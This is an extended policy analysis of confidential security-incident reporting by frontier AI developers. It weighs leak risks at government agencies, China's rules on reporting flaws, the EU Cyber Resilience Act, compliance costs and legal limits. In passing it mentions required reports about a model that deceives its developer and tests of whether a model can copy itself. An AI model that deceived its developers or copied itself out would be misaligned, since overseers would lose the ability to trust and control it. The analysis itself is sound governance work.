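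If public notification made companies only slightly more careful, despite angry customers and newspaper stories, a confidential description of a developer's security is unlikely to do much through embarrassment alone. Disclosure has worked better where someone else checked the information and customers could easily respond. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study of restaurants that had to disclose their hygiene quality, which found that inspection scores rose and fewer people caught diseases from food. Health inspectors gave the scores, and diners could choose a cleaner restaurant.

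Kesari's result on notice to regulators is more encouraging for confidential reporting, provided the authority can do something useful with the reports. A state regulator can investigate a company or recover money for its customers. An AI authority could tell other developers how an attack worked or ask a cloud company to cancel a stolen access key, but it could not make a stolen copy of the weights useless to the thief. The result therefore supports reporting misuse, and methods an attacker may use again, more strongly than it supports reporting a completed theft.

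The authority would also have to persuade developers that it had useful expertise. The Dutch security managers whom Nieuwesteeg interviewed already shared information with competitors and saw little reason to cooperate more closely with the government, because they didn't regard it as a centre of expertise. A frontier developer with a large security team might likewise see little reason to cooperate with a small state office, but it might be more willing to work with an intelligence agency that could tell it which foreign group had broken in.

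European data protection law separates reports to an authority from notices to the public, so it could have provided a useful comparison. Nieuwesteeg and Faure (2018), in *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of the EU Data Breach Notification Obligation*, explain that a company normally has 72 hours to tell the authority about a breach that poses a risk to people, but has to tell those people only if the risk is high. They wrote just as the duty took effect, before there were data to test it. The 2022 US law on incident reporting by critical infrastructure, which Kesari describes as mainly a national security law, may eventually provide a closer parallel.

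Until then, the defence contractors' experience is the best guide to how reporting works against foreign states, although nobody has measured its effect. Contractors had to report by a short deadline to a recipient with expertise, and they had to meet a detailed security standard. No American state's rules for frontier AI combine all three features. Some contractors still lacked basic protections, and the government found out only when it sent auditors.

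## Could the reports help the adversaries they are meant to stop?

Defence contractors report break-ins to a department that foreign spies also try to break into, and AI developers who reported to government would have the same problem. BIS's draft rule would have gathered each developer's planned training runs, defences and dangerous test results in one office. An intruder who copied those records would learn which developer was about to finish a powerful model, what guarded it and what it could do. If developers also listed their unfixed software flaws, as Kolt and colleagues want, the records might show the intruder how to break into the developers' systems.

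Storing the reports in one place adds more risk than making an extra copy of each. Suppose (with invented figures) that a foreign intelligence service has an independent 10 percent chance of breaking into each of five developers and stealing its security plan. Its chance of getting all five plans is 1 in 100,000. If the developers also file their plans with an agency that the service has a separate 10 percent chance of breaking into, the chance of getting all five rises to about 10 percent. The risk to any single plan rises from 10 to 19 percent.

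An attacker who obtained a developer's security plan would still have to breach the developer's security and steal the model weights, so the plan would make the most difference to attackers who would otherwise narrowly fail. Amateurs could do little with it. The most capable states could discover much of it themselves, though having it would save them time and help them avoid setting off alarms.

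### When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Peter Swire, an American law professor, studied a more general version of this problem. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) contrasted the computer experts' saying "there is no security through obscurity" with the military and intelligence saying "loose lips sink ships". *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), also by Swire, explains when each saying is right.

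The answer depends on how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Open-source programmers assume that publishing their code teaches attackers little and lets many people find and fix mistakes, so they publish it. Publishing the route of a troop ship would help attackers a lot and defenders hardly at all, so navies keep it secret. If disclosing information would help both sides a lot, it is best to share it only with selected defenders.

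Attackers gain less from a disclosure if they could have learned the same thing by attacking. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) explains that Swire therefore considers how often attackers can attack, how much they learn from each attempt, and whether they share what they find.

Secrecy about defences is much more useful against theft than against misuse. People trying to get a chatbot past its safeguards can send thousands of prompts, read every answer and post the successful prompts online, so hiding a weakness from them rarely works for long. A spy trying to reach a developer's model weights may get only a few attempts before someone notices, and may not learn why they failed.

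Swire concluded that computer security and physical security do not necessarily differ. The security researcher Dave Aitel objected that people know if someone has stolen their chair but may not know if someone has hacked them. This is a problem for a file of reports, because a hacker could copy developers' security plans without leaving a trace, and the developers would not know to change their security as they would after a burglary.

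A report to government also differs from the disclosures Swire had in mind, because attackers see it only if it leaks. Let *D* be the loss that defenders avoid if the agency uses the report well, *q* the chance that it does, *H* the extra loss if the report leaks, and *p* the chance of a leak. Reporting improves security if

*qD* > *pH*.

Under the invented figures used earlier for the warning chain, an office that has received a report turns it into effective protection 17.5 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5). If *D* and *H* are equal, reporting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a leak is below 17.5 percent. But for a flaw in software that one developer wrote for its own use, *D* is close to zero, because that developer already knows about the flaw and nobody else has it, so even a small chance of a leak makes reporting a bad idea. An incompetent office is less likely to turn a report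 into protection and also more likely to leak it, since people who can't understand a report probably can't guard it well either.

The table applies this reasoning to what an AI report might contain.

| Content | Value to a foreign intelligence service | Value to defenders other than the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Location of a large cluster | Low, since it can usually find the site anyway | Some, for physical protection |
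| Dates of planned training runs | High before the run | Some, if officials check the defences in time |
| General description of defences | Low | Some, for finding gaps that developers share |
| Network layout, alarm settings and names of staff with access | High | Almost none |
| Unfixed flaw in one developer's own software | High | None |
| Unfixed flaw in software that many developers use | High until they patch it | High |
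| Finding that a model has a dangerous ability | Some, because it shows which model to steal | High, if they can prepare |
| How a past break-in worked | Low once developers have closed the hole | High |

Cluster locations are probably among the least sensitive items in the reports. A data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide, and Epoch AI maps the largest ones from satellite images and public permits. Training dates deserve more protection, because a thief who obtained a quarterly list of planned runs would know when to expect finished weights that the developer had not yet released.

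Results from tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to classify. Officials who want to prepare defences need to know that a model can help someone make a pathogen. They rarely need the prompts that produced that help, which a terrorist with access to the model could use. Other developers might need the prompts to test their own models, which is a reason to share them with selected defenders.

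### Break-ins at government agencies

The closest parallel to a file of AI security plans is the one the US government kept on chemical plants. An anti-terrorism programme required plants holding dangerous chemicals to submit information through an online tool run by the cybersecurity agency CISA. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, this information could include a plant's address and weaknesses, the amount of each chemical it held, where its security features were, and the types of fences, alarms and computer defences it used.

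An intruder got into the tool's Ivanti remote access device between January 23 and 26, 2024, installed a hidden program for running commands, and used it several times over two days. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had moved beyond the device or copied any data. CISA had encrypted the plants' information and kept the keys where someone with that kind of access could not reach them. It warned that the intruder might have seen the security plans, but nobody has shown that this happened.

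The encryption may well have protected the plants, so the case partly supports those who want governments to hold such files. But four days before the intrusion began, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect their own Ivanti devices of the same kind. Congress had let the chemical programme's legal authority lapse the previous July, so CISA was still holding the plans six months after it had lost the power to enforce them. CISA (2024) dated its letter to the plants June 20, 146 days after it discovered the intrusion. If the intruder had copied the plans, a plant that relied on the letter for warning would have gone almost five months without knowing that the intruder could read about its defences.

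Hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the Commerce Department's email in 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that they had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the official and personal mailboxes of Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce. The hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge proof that they were legitimate users, and they had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

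About 15 months after this intrusion, BIS, a bureau of the same department, proposed that AI developers send their quarterly notices by email. No such notices existed when the hackers broke in, because President Biden had not yet signed the order that led to them. But the same kind of attack a few years later could have given China a list of American training runs six months in advance.

The board also described how the State Department discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed. The department had paid Microsoft for a premium service that recorded who opened emails, and had written its own alert to look for odd patterns. An agency without that service could not have run the same check, which supports Aitel's point that the owner of a stolen file may not know about the theft.

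Neither case is a confirmed theft of companies' security plans. In the best-known confirmed theft of a large government file, hackers stole the background-check records of 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, which disclosed the theft in 2015. Many of those people had provided the information because their jobs required it. US officials blamed China for the theft.

Governments now also face attackers who use AI. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told British MPs that AI tools had enabled a major attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. He said there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. He also said Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined,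 although victims may also have become better at recognising them. Burnham wants an international agreement under which AI developers would report incidents swiftly to governments, which would have to protect those reports from the same attackers.

### When a government exploits what companies report

A government can also misuse reports without anyone breaking in. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China that discover a software flaw in a product they make or use have had to report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the ministry and the product's owner, so the government usually hears about it before the public does.

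Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, traced where these reports go. The rule requires the industry ministry to share them with China's national emergency response centre for computer security, which runs a database whose partners can read the reports. Its listed partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor that the researchers connect to the hacking of an American health insurer.

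This is strong evidence that the security ministry can see the reports, but it comes from rules and membership lists, which don't show which flaws the ministry has used. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) goes further and states as fact that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called the new rule a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that Microsoft had less than a year of data.

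Cary and Del Rosso also found that the security ministry has a separate database, to which 151 cybersecurity companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones. The companies supply these flaws under a different arrangement from the 2021 rule. The researchers consider it almost certain that the ministry evaluates these flaws for use in attacks.

The rule may have hurt Chinese defenders too. After it took effect, the emergency response centre published fewer flaws in its database, and in 2022 it stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems there. Cary and Del Rosso think the centre was probably waiting for patches. That is a sensible reason to delay, but a factory that doesn't know about a flaw can't take other precautions in the meantime.

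The rule could affect American AI developers. A company that supplies equipment to their data centres and also does business in China must tell the Chinese government within two days of finding a flaw in its product. The developer might not hear about the flaw until a patch is ready.

Democratic governments' intelligence services also want unfixed flaws. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that researchers traced to the US National Security Agency. Within a month, the WannaCry ransomware was using one of them to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. An intelligence agency that helped a frontier developer identify a foreign hacker might also want to use the flaw the hacker had exploited. A reporting law could forbid officials from using developers' reports for espionage or attacks, but developers would still have to trust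 a secretive agency to comply.

### The EU's compromise

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. In October 2023, while legislators were debating a draft, about 50 security experts signed an open letter opposing its requirement to report within 24 hours. They warned that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws, that spies and criminals would try to steal it, and that governments might use it for surveillance. They asked legislators to ban such uses and to require reports only once a patch was available.

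Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline, and the duty took effect on September 11, 2026. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that manufacturers file on a single online platform. The report goes to ENISA and to one national response team, which passes it to the teams in every other country where the product is available. For a product sold throughout the EU, that means 28 recipients. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 25 percent.

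The EU's duty is much narrower than China's. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* points out that companies must report a newly discovered flaw only when there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it. At least one attacker therefore already knows about every reported flaw. In Swire's terms, a leak teaches attackers less than it would if companies had to report every flaw, but it could still alert thousands of criminals to a flaw that only one group had known about.

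The deadlines also keep some of the most useful details out of the early reports. The 24-hour warning needs to include little more than where in the EU the product is available. The 72-hour notification adds general information and an initial assessment. A manufacturer doesn't have to file its final report on a flaw until 14 days after a patch or other fix is available, by which time careful customers will have installed it.

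The national team that first receives a report can also delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances, which a separate EU regulation specifies. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) notes that in some of these cases even ENISA at first sees only part of the information. The experts' warning has influenced the debate, but it's too early to say whether they were right. No leak from the platform appears to have become public, but the platform has operated for less than three months, and the owner of a leaked file may not know it leaked.

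### Ways to keep a report secret

People who favour reporting reply that the law already protects what companies submit. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, on which BIS relied, forbids officials from disclosing information that a company has asked them to keep confidential. An official who deliberately breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. But the President may allow disclosure by determining that secrecy would be "contrary to the interest of the national defense".

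A developer might worry that a President would use this exception to embarrass the company or help a rival. But a government needs an exception like this to warn other developers. If spies had broken into one company through software its competitors also used, the President could decide that keeping quiet would harm national defence. A better law would let a named official send such a warning within hours and require the official to leave out the victim's name and trade secrets.

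Under California's SB 53, the state's public records law does not cover incident reports or the summaries that large developers send about internal use of their models. The state must allow only staff who need those summaries to see them. Before officials share an incident report with other parts of government, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, national security and the developer's own cybersecurity. Every agency that receives a copy then has to protect it.

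Article 78 of the EU's AI Act is stricter in some useful ways. Authorities may request only the information they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. A similar deletion rule for the US chemical programme might have led CISA to destroy the plants' security plans before the intruder arrived. BIS may likewise still hold developers' answers to its January 2024 survey, although President Trump revoked the order behind it nearly two years ago.

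These laws can stop a journalist or competitor from getting a report by requesting it, and may deter an official from leaking it, but they do nothing to deter a foreign intelligence officer. The federal government could store the most sensitive reports on a classified network with no connection to the internet, which would make a remote break-in like the one at CISA far harder. It would still have to trust the people with access. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for posting classified documents in an online chat group.

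Classification also slows down warnings. A developer's security engineer without a clearance couldn't read the report, so someone would have to write an unclassified version and get it approved while the attackers moved on to the next company. California has no power to classify information.

The simplest protection is for the agency to collect less. A developer could report that it has a serious flaw in the system guarding its weights, when it expects to fix the flaw and what it is doing until then, but leave out how the flaw works. It would keep the technical description on its own premises, where an official could read it. The agency could hold a cryptographic hash of the description, a short code that would no longer match if the developer later changed the text. Anyone who stole the hash could not reconstruct the description from it.

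This approach has limits. A spy who learns that a serious flaw will remain until March has a reason to search hard for it before then. Officials also can't tell other developers how to protect themselves if they don't know how the flaw works. When a flaw is in shared software, the developer should therefore immediately send the details to the software's maker, who can write the patch, and tell the government it has done so. The government mainly needs full technical details quickly when the maker doesn't respond or attackers are already using the flaw against several companies.

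### The cost of secrecy to outside scrutiny

The more a government does to keep reports secret, the harder it is for anyone else to check what it does with them. A 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how much can be withheld from readers, although it was voluntary and was done by a research organisation, METR, rather than a government. Anthropic let METR examine how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and internal staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages.

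In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and METR discloses in the report that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

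Losing the removed evidence is serious because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. A second group of experts might have read it differently. A government might also respond differently to a speed-up of 1.3 times than to one of three times, but outsiders can't use the best evidence to narrow the range.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company made the redactions because the information was commercially sensitive and because publishing it could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Swire's later paper *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats security and competition as separate motives for secrecy. The same redaction can serve both, by keeping dangerous methods from careless or hostile developers and by protecting Anthropic's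 lead over its competitors. A reader who can't see the missing text can't tell which motive mattered more.

A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. On December 4, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good reason not to publish information doesn't justify withholding it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He is right about the commercial reason, but the security reason is harder to dismiss because Parliament could leak the report or lose it to hackers. However, the company's letter didn't argue that the committee would fail to protect it.

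METR's access still let it tell readers things that a company's public account could not. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had in July were low. But METR had seen the private version of the report and other internal data, and it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

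A government office that receives confidential reports could similarly publish its conclusions, state whether they depend on withheld evidence, and let a few outside experts with clearances check them. It could also publish, after a delay, how many reports it received, how many led to a warning and how long each warning took. Because there are so few frontier developers, it would have to leave out anything that identified one. Figures like the 146 days CISA took to write to the chemical plants are of little use to a spy, but legislators could use them to judge whether the office should receive the reports at all.

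## What does reporting cost, and does the law allow it?

Reporting could lead to leaks, and it takes up companies' time. BIS estimated that its draft rule would take 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies reported, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work. BIS did not estimate what those hours would cost, but if we assume $300 an hour to allow for lawyers and senior engineers, each company would have spent about $100,000 a year.

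That sum is small for a frontier developer. It is 0.13 percent of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4 and 0.01 percent of $1 billion, and companies have invested more than $1 billion in the most powerful models of 2026.

BIS's estimate may be too low. It works out to about 83 hours a quarter for all of a company's notices and answers, and the Federal Register notice does not break down those hours. BIS planned to collect the reports under an existing approval for its industry surveys, and thought the extra work did not require changing that approval's cost estimates. But even at ten times BIS's figure, a company would spend only about $1 million a year.

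Annual reports, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred, would have saved each company at most 250 hours a year by BIS's figures, or $75,000 at the same rate. That saving seems too small to justify letting officials learn about a training run months later. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) proposed adding a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of chips.

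### The critical infrastructure law

Congress has already accepted much larger costs for a much wider group. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) covers sectors such as energy, banking and information technology. Once CISA's final rule takes effect, covered organisations will have to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The law protects them from liability for submitting a report and lets CISA subpoena organisations that fail to report.

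CISA (2024) estimated the costs of its draft rule for 2023 to 2033.

| | BIS draft rule | CIRCIA draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations covered | 0 to 15 | 316,244 |
| Reports | Quarterly, so up to 60 a year | 210,525 over 11 years |
| Burden on industry | 5,000 hours a year | $1.4 billion over 11 years |
| Cost to government | No estimate in the notice | $1.2 billion over 11 years |

The rule would cost industry about $4,400 per organisation over the whole period, and the largest part of that is the cost of learning what the rule requires. CISA expects so many fewer reports than there are organisations that at least a third of them would never file one. The government would spend about $5,700 for each report it received, and SecurityWeek noted that CISA had requested $116 million for the programme for 2025 alone. An AI office like the one O'Brien and colleagues costed would be much cheaper,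 at $8 million a year.

CIRCIA could also fill the largest gap in the state AI laws: California, New York and Illinois don't require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody is hurt. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rule will generally cover any company in these sectors that is too large to count as a small business, and reportable incidents include a substantial loss of confidentiality. A spy who copied a model's weights would seem to cause such a loss, so a large American developer would have to report the theft within 72 hours.

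However, the final rule may differ from the draft. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), Fein, Skeath and Leslie expect CISA's June meetings with industry to lead to important changes. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule and two later targets, partly because a lapse in government funding forced it to postpone the meetings. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) says CISA sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, and the review was still under way on November 11. National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, almost five years after Congress passed the law. A federal reporting law for AI could take effect more quickly because it would cover far fewer companies, but frontier models change a great deal even in one year.

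### An hour during an attack

An hour of staff time is worth far more in the first days after a break-in than in a quiet month, and an estimate in hours doesn't reflect that difference. Only a few people may understand the intrusion well enough to describe it, and the company needs the same people to stop it.

Suppose (with invented figures) that six engineers each work 12 hours a day to contain a break-in, and the job takes 216 hours of work in total. They finish in three days. If they also have to write four reports to different authorities, at 15 hours of work per report, the total rises to 276 hours and they finish about 20 hours later. At $300 an hour the reports cost only $18,000, but the intruder has had about 20 more hours in the company's systems.

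Companies in other industries have described this problem to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. GAO held two panels with 12 industry representatives in May 2025. In its *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025), participants say that senior staff divide their time between resolving an incident and reporting it. A few participants, meaning two to four, say their staff spend more than half their time complying with cybersecurity rules. That figure covers all compliance, not just reporting, and comes from people with an interest in lighter regulation. A few participants also say that executives were reluctant to invest in security before regulations required it.

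GAO heard similar complaints from a third panel, described in *Cybersecurity Regulations* (March 2026). One participant asked, "Do I focus on compliance, or do I focus on securing my infrastructure?"

Legislators can avoid most of the delay by asking for very little at first. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does this by requiring a brief warning within 24 hours. If each of the four authorities in the example accepted a notice that took half an hour to write, and waited for the full report until the engineers had contained the attack, the delay would fall from 20 hours to about 40 minutes.

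### One break-in, several reports

A frontier developer might easily owe four reports after a single intrusion. Suppose the developer is publicly traded, sells to the Department of Defense and follows the EU's Code, and an intruder takes its model weights, some protected military information and the personal data of European customers.

| Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Department of Defense | 72 hours from discovery |
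| European data protection authority | Normally 72 hours from learning of the breach |
| EU AI Office | 5 days, on the more natural reading of the Code |
| Investors and the public | 4 business days after the company decides the attack is material |
| CISA, if the final CIRCIA rule follows the draft | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |

GAO counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations in a July 2026 report, also titled *Cybersecurity Regulations*, and found that 80 of them require companies to report something. Forty-eight, from 27 agencies, require incident reports. No company has to follow all 48, because many apply to a single sector. Financial services has 15 and information technology has seven, some of which apply only to government contractors. GAO searched the regulations by keyword and calls the overlap only "potentially duplicative", so the count shows where duplication is possible,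 not how often companies file the same report twice.

The Department of Homeland Security had counted 45 incident reporting requirements in 2023, using a different method. It recommended a standard definition of a reportable incident and a common form, according to Federal News Network. It also recommended a single portal for filing, according to The Washington Times (2023). GAO found that by May 2026 the department had not reported what it had done about these recommendations. In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA's final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

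CISA's draft would excuse a company from reporting to CISA if it had already sent a similar report to another federal agency within a similar time, and CISA had an agreement with that agency. A report to California or the EU would not count. California's SB 53 lets the state designate a federal reporting rule that companies may follow instead of the state's, but the federal rule has to be about as strict. CIRCIA might not qualify because it covers cyber incidents but not a model that deceives its developer.

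A more modest solution would be for several authorities to accept the same report. On November 9, CISA updated its form for companies' voluntary reports to cover attackers' methods in the standard terms of MITRE's catalogue, which makes incidents easier to compare, according to MeriTalk. If all four authorities in the earlier example accepted one 15-hour report, reporting would delay the engineers by five hours instead of 20.

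### Do reporting duties protect the largest companies?

Large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue, so critics say that regulation protects them from competitors. OpenAI made this argument in a 2025 letter to Governor Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." A year later OpenAI asked California for stricter rules. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said that such rules could create a "moat" around established developers but might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

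Kimura was talking about OpenAI's proposals for monitoring and stronger cybersecurity. These would cost much more than reporting, because a developer would have to build new safeguards rather than just describe its existing ones to an official. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The compute threshold also excludes most small companies. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, a training run at the American threshold would take

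10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to about $140 million. Newer chips do the work more cheaply, but even if the training run cost a tenth as much, $100,000 for a year's reporting would add only 0.7 percent. That seems unlikely to stop a company that could afford the run.

Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, questioned BIS's use of computing thresholds. These thresholds miss capable but cheaply trained models such as DeepSeek's V3, but a rule without them would need another way to spare small developers. The state laws add a revenue threshold of $500 million for their most demanding duties. The complaint about small companies applies better to CIRCIA, since CRN's *CISA* reports that 310,855 of the organisations covered by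 the draft, or 98 percent, would count as small.

Exempting small developers from reporting creates a security risk, because a small developer may have a valuable model and weak defences. Legislators could excuse it from periodic reports but still require it to report any theft of its model's weights. That duty would take almost none of its time unless somebody stole them.

### Does the Defense Production Act allow continuing reports?

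No court has decided whether the Defense Production Act lets the government require continuing reports on AI, because BIS never finished the rule and no company appears to have sued over the January 2024 survey.

The Act's wording favours the government. The President can require whatever reports are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the Act, including for industry studies. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security. The wording does not limit the government to one report per company, and BIS argued that it needed an "ongoing assessment" because the industry changes quickly.

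The best argument against the rule is that the reports must serve the Act's other purposes, such as prioritizing military orders and expanding production the country needs. A study of an industry normally ends, but BIS wanted reports every quarter for as long as a company kept training large models. Many of those companies earn most of their money from civilian customers. Opponents could cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. They could also cite *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), after which courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

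The government would probably have had the stronger case on the security questions, because asking how a developer protects a model that the armed forces might use is close to the Act's purpose. Its case for demanding tests of whether a model can copy itself was weaker, because BIS had to argue that the results would help it decide what the defence industry needed. Opponents would also find it difficult to call 5,000 hours of paperwork vastly significant, though they would say that the real issue was federal control over a major new technology.

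Congress could avoid the dispute by writing a reporting duty into law, as it did with CIRCIA. Congress has to renew much of the Defense Production Act every few years, including the power to demand information, so it could add or exclude AI then.

### Compelled reports and free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. The strongest precedents against reporting duties are two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached the same conclusion about a duty to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful content. California pointed out that those assessments would stay confidential,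 but the court held that the First Amendment still applied.

Both laws required companies to give opinions about controversial speech. In *NetChoice*, the court said that requiring businesses to measure and report other kinds of risk might not be a problem. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's claim that it had a free-speech right to withhold a list of its holdings from the regulator.

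A report that someone copied a model's weights on March 1 should therefore be fairly safe from a legal challenge, because it states a fact about the company's own business and goes to an agency in confidence. A published account of how a developer judges catastrophic risk is more vulnerable, because it requires opinions and a developer could argue that some of the risks, such as a model giving dangerous information, are about speech. A court could strike down the duty to publish such an account but keep the duty to report incidents.

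### May a state act on national security?

Opponents of the state laws say that national security is a federal responsibility and that developers can't follow 50 different sets of rules. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California disclosure law on similar grounds. The law required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. The court ruled five to four that the law interfered with the President's agreements with European governments about those claims.

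SB 53 creates no such obvious conflict. It does not regulate how developers deal with foreign governments, and a developer can report to California and still accept a voluntary federal review of its model. State breach notification laws already apply whether the hacker is a local criminal or a foreign spy. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court also gave states considerable freedom to affect business in other states when it upheld California's standards for pork, most of which came from farms outside the state.

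In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The President can't cancel a state law by executive order, but Congress can override one. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard, but the FCC would have a harder time overriding state laws. Congress gave it authority over communications by wire and radio, and states would probably argue that this doesn't cover training an AI model.

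If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers might still have to report break-ins to CISA under CIRCIA. But the states would lose their right to reports about dangerous behaviour by models, and no federal agency would gain that right.

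## Would standards, audits or voluntary agreements do better than reporting alone?

Mitch and colleagues at RAND studied seven American security regimes and used what they learned to set out four ways of getting frontier developers to protect their models better. None of the four is a reporting duty alone. Three include incident reports, always alongside a security standard and outside audits.

### RAND's four approaches

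The strictest approach is a law under which an institute in the Commerce Department sets and enforces security standards. A developer's duties would depend on how much computation it used for training. Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it would have to adopt a list of required controls, which could roughly match SL3, and show that it could stop state hackers from reaching the weights. Between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations, it would need only the required controls and a yearly audit. A model like DeepSeek's V3 would fall into this middle group if an American company trained it, but current state laws would not cover it.

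Developers would report serious break-ins within 72 hours. Every quarter they would also report failed intrusions and how long they took to detect and respond to incidents. Officials could check these reports by inspecting the company, interviewing its staff and having government hackers attack it. A developer that fell short would get a deadline, such as 30 days for a critical failure. If it missed the deadline, it could face fines and eventually an order to stop training or releasing models. In the industries that RAND studied, officials seldom punished companies and mostly used the threat of punishment to get problems fixed.

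A second approach uses the government's buying power. Federal agencies would buy AI only from developers that met a security standard, but a developer that didn't need government customers could ignore it. The standard would also have to cover developers' own development systems, because a spy could otherwise steal a less protected copy of the model from them. Mitch and colleagues point out that agencies already use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through government-approved cloud services, which doesn't oblige the developers to apply the same controls to their development systems.

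In the third approach, developers would form a consortium that certified its members' security. The members would understand the technical problems well, but might set easy standards to keep one another from leaving. RAND found that industry bodies for electricity and card payments still depended on government-authorised powers to enforce their rules. In the fourth approach, developers would regulate themselves and the government would offer them help, including intelligence about attackers, mock attacks and staff vetting.

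| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | High | High | High |
| Standards for federal suppliers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements from case studies and interviews, and nobody has measured how many break-ins each approach would prevent. Even the strictest standards, rated "high" for security, would aim for SL3 and SL4, which on RAND's scale would not stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

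Mitch and colleagues say the choice of approach should depend mainly on how dangerous frontier AI is and whether companies already have enough reason to protect it, so they don't recommend one approach for everyone. Someone who expects a stolen model to cause a catastrophe should accept a heavier burden than someone who expects it only to cost the developer some sales.

### Voluntary cooperation

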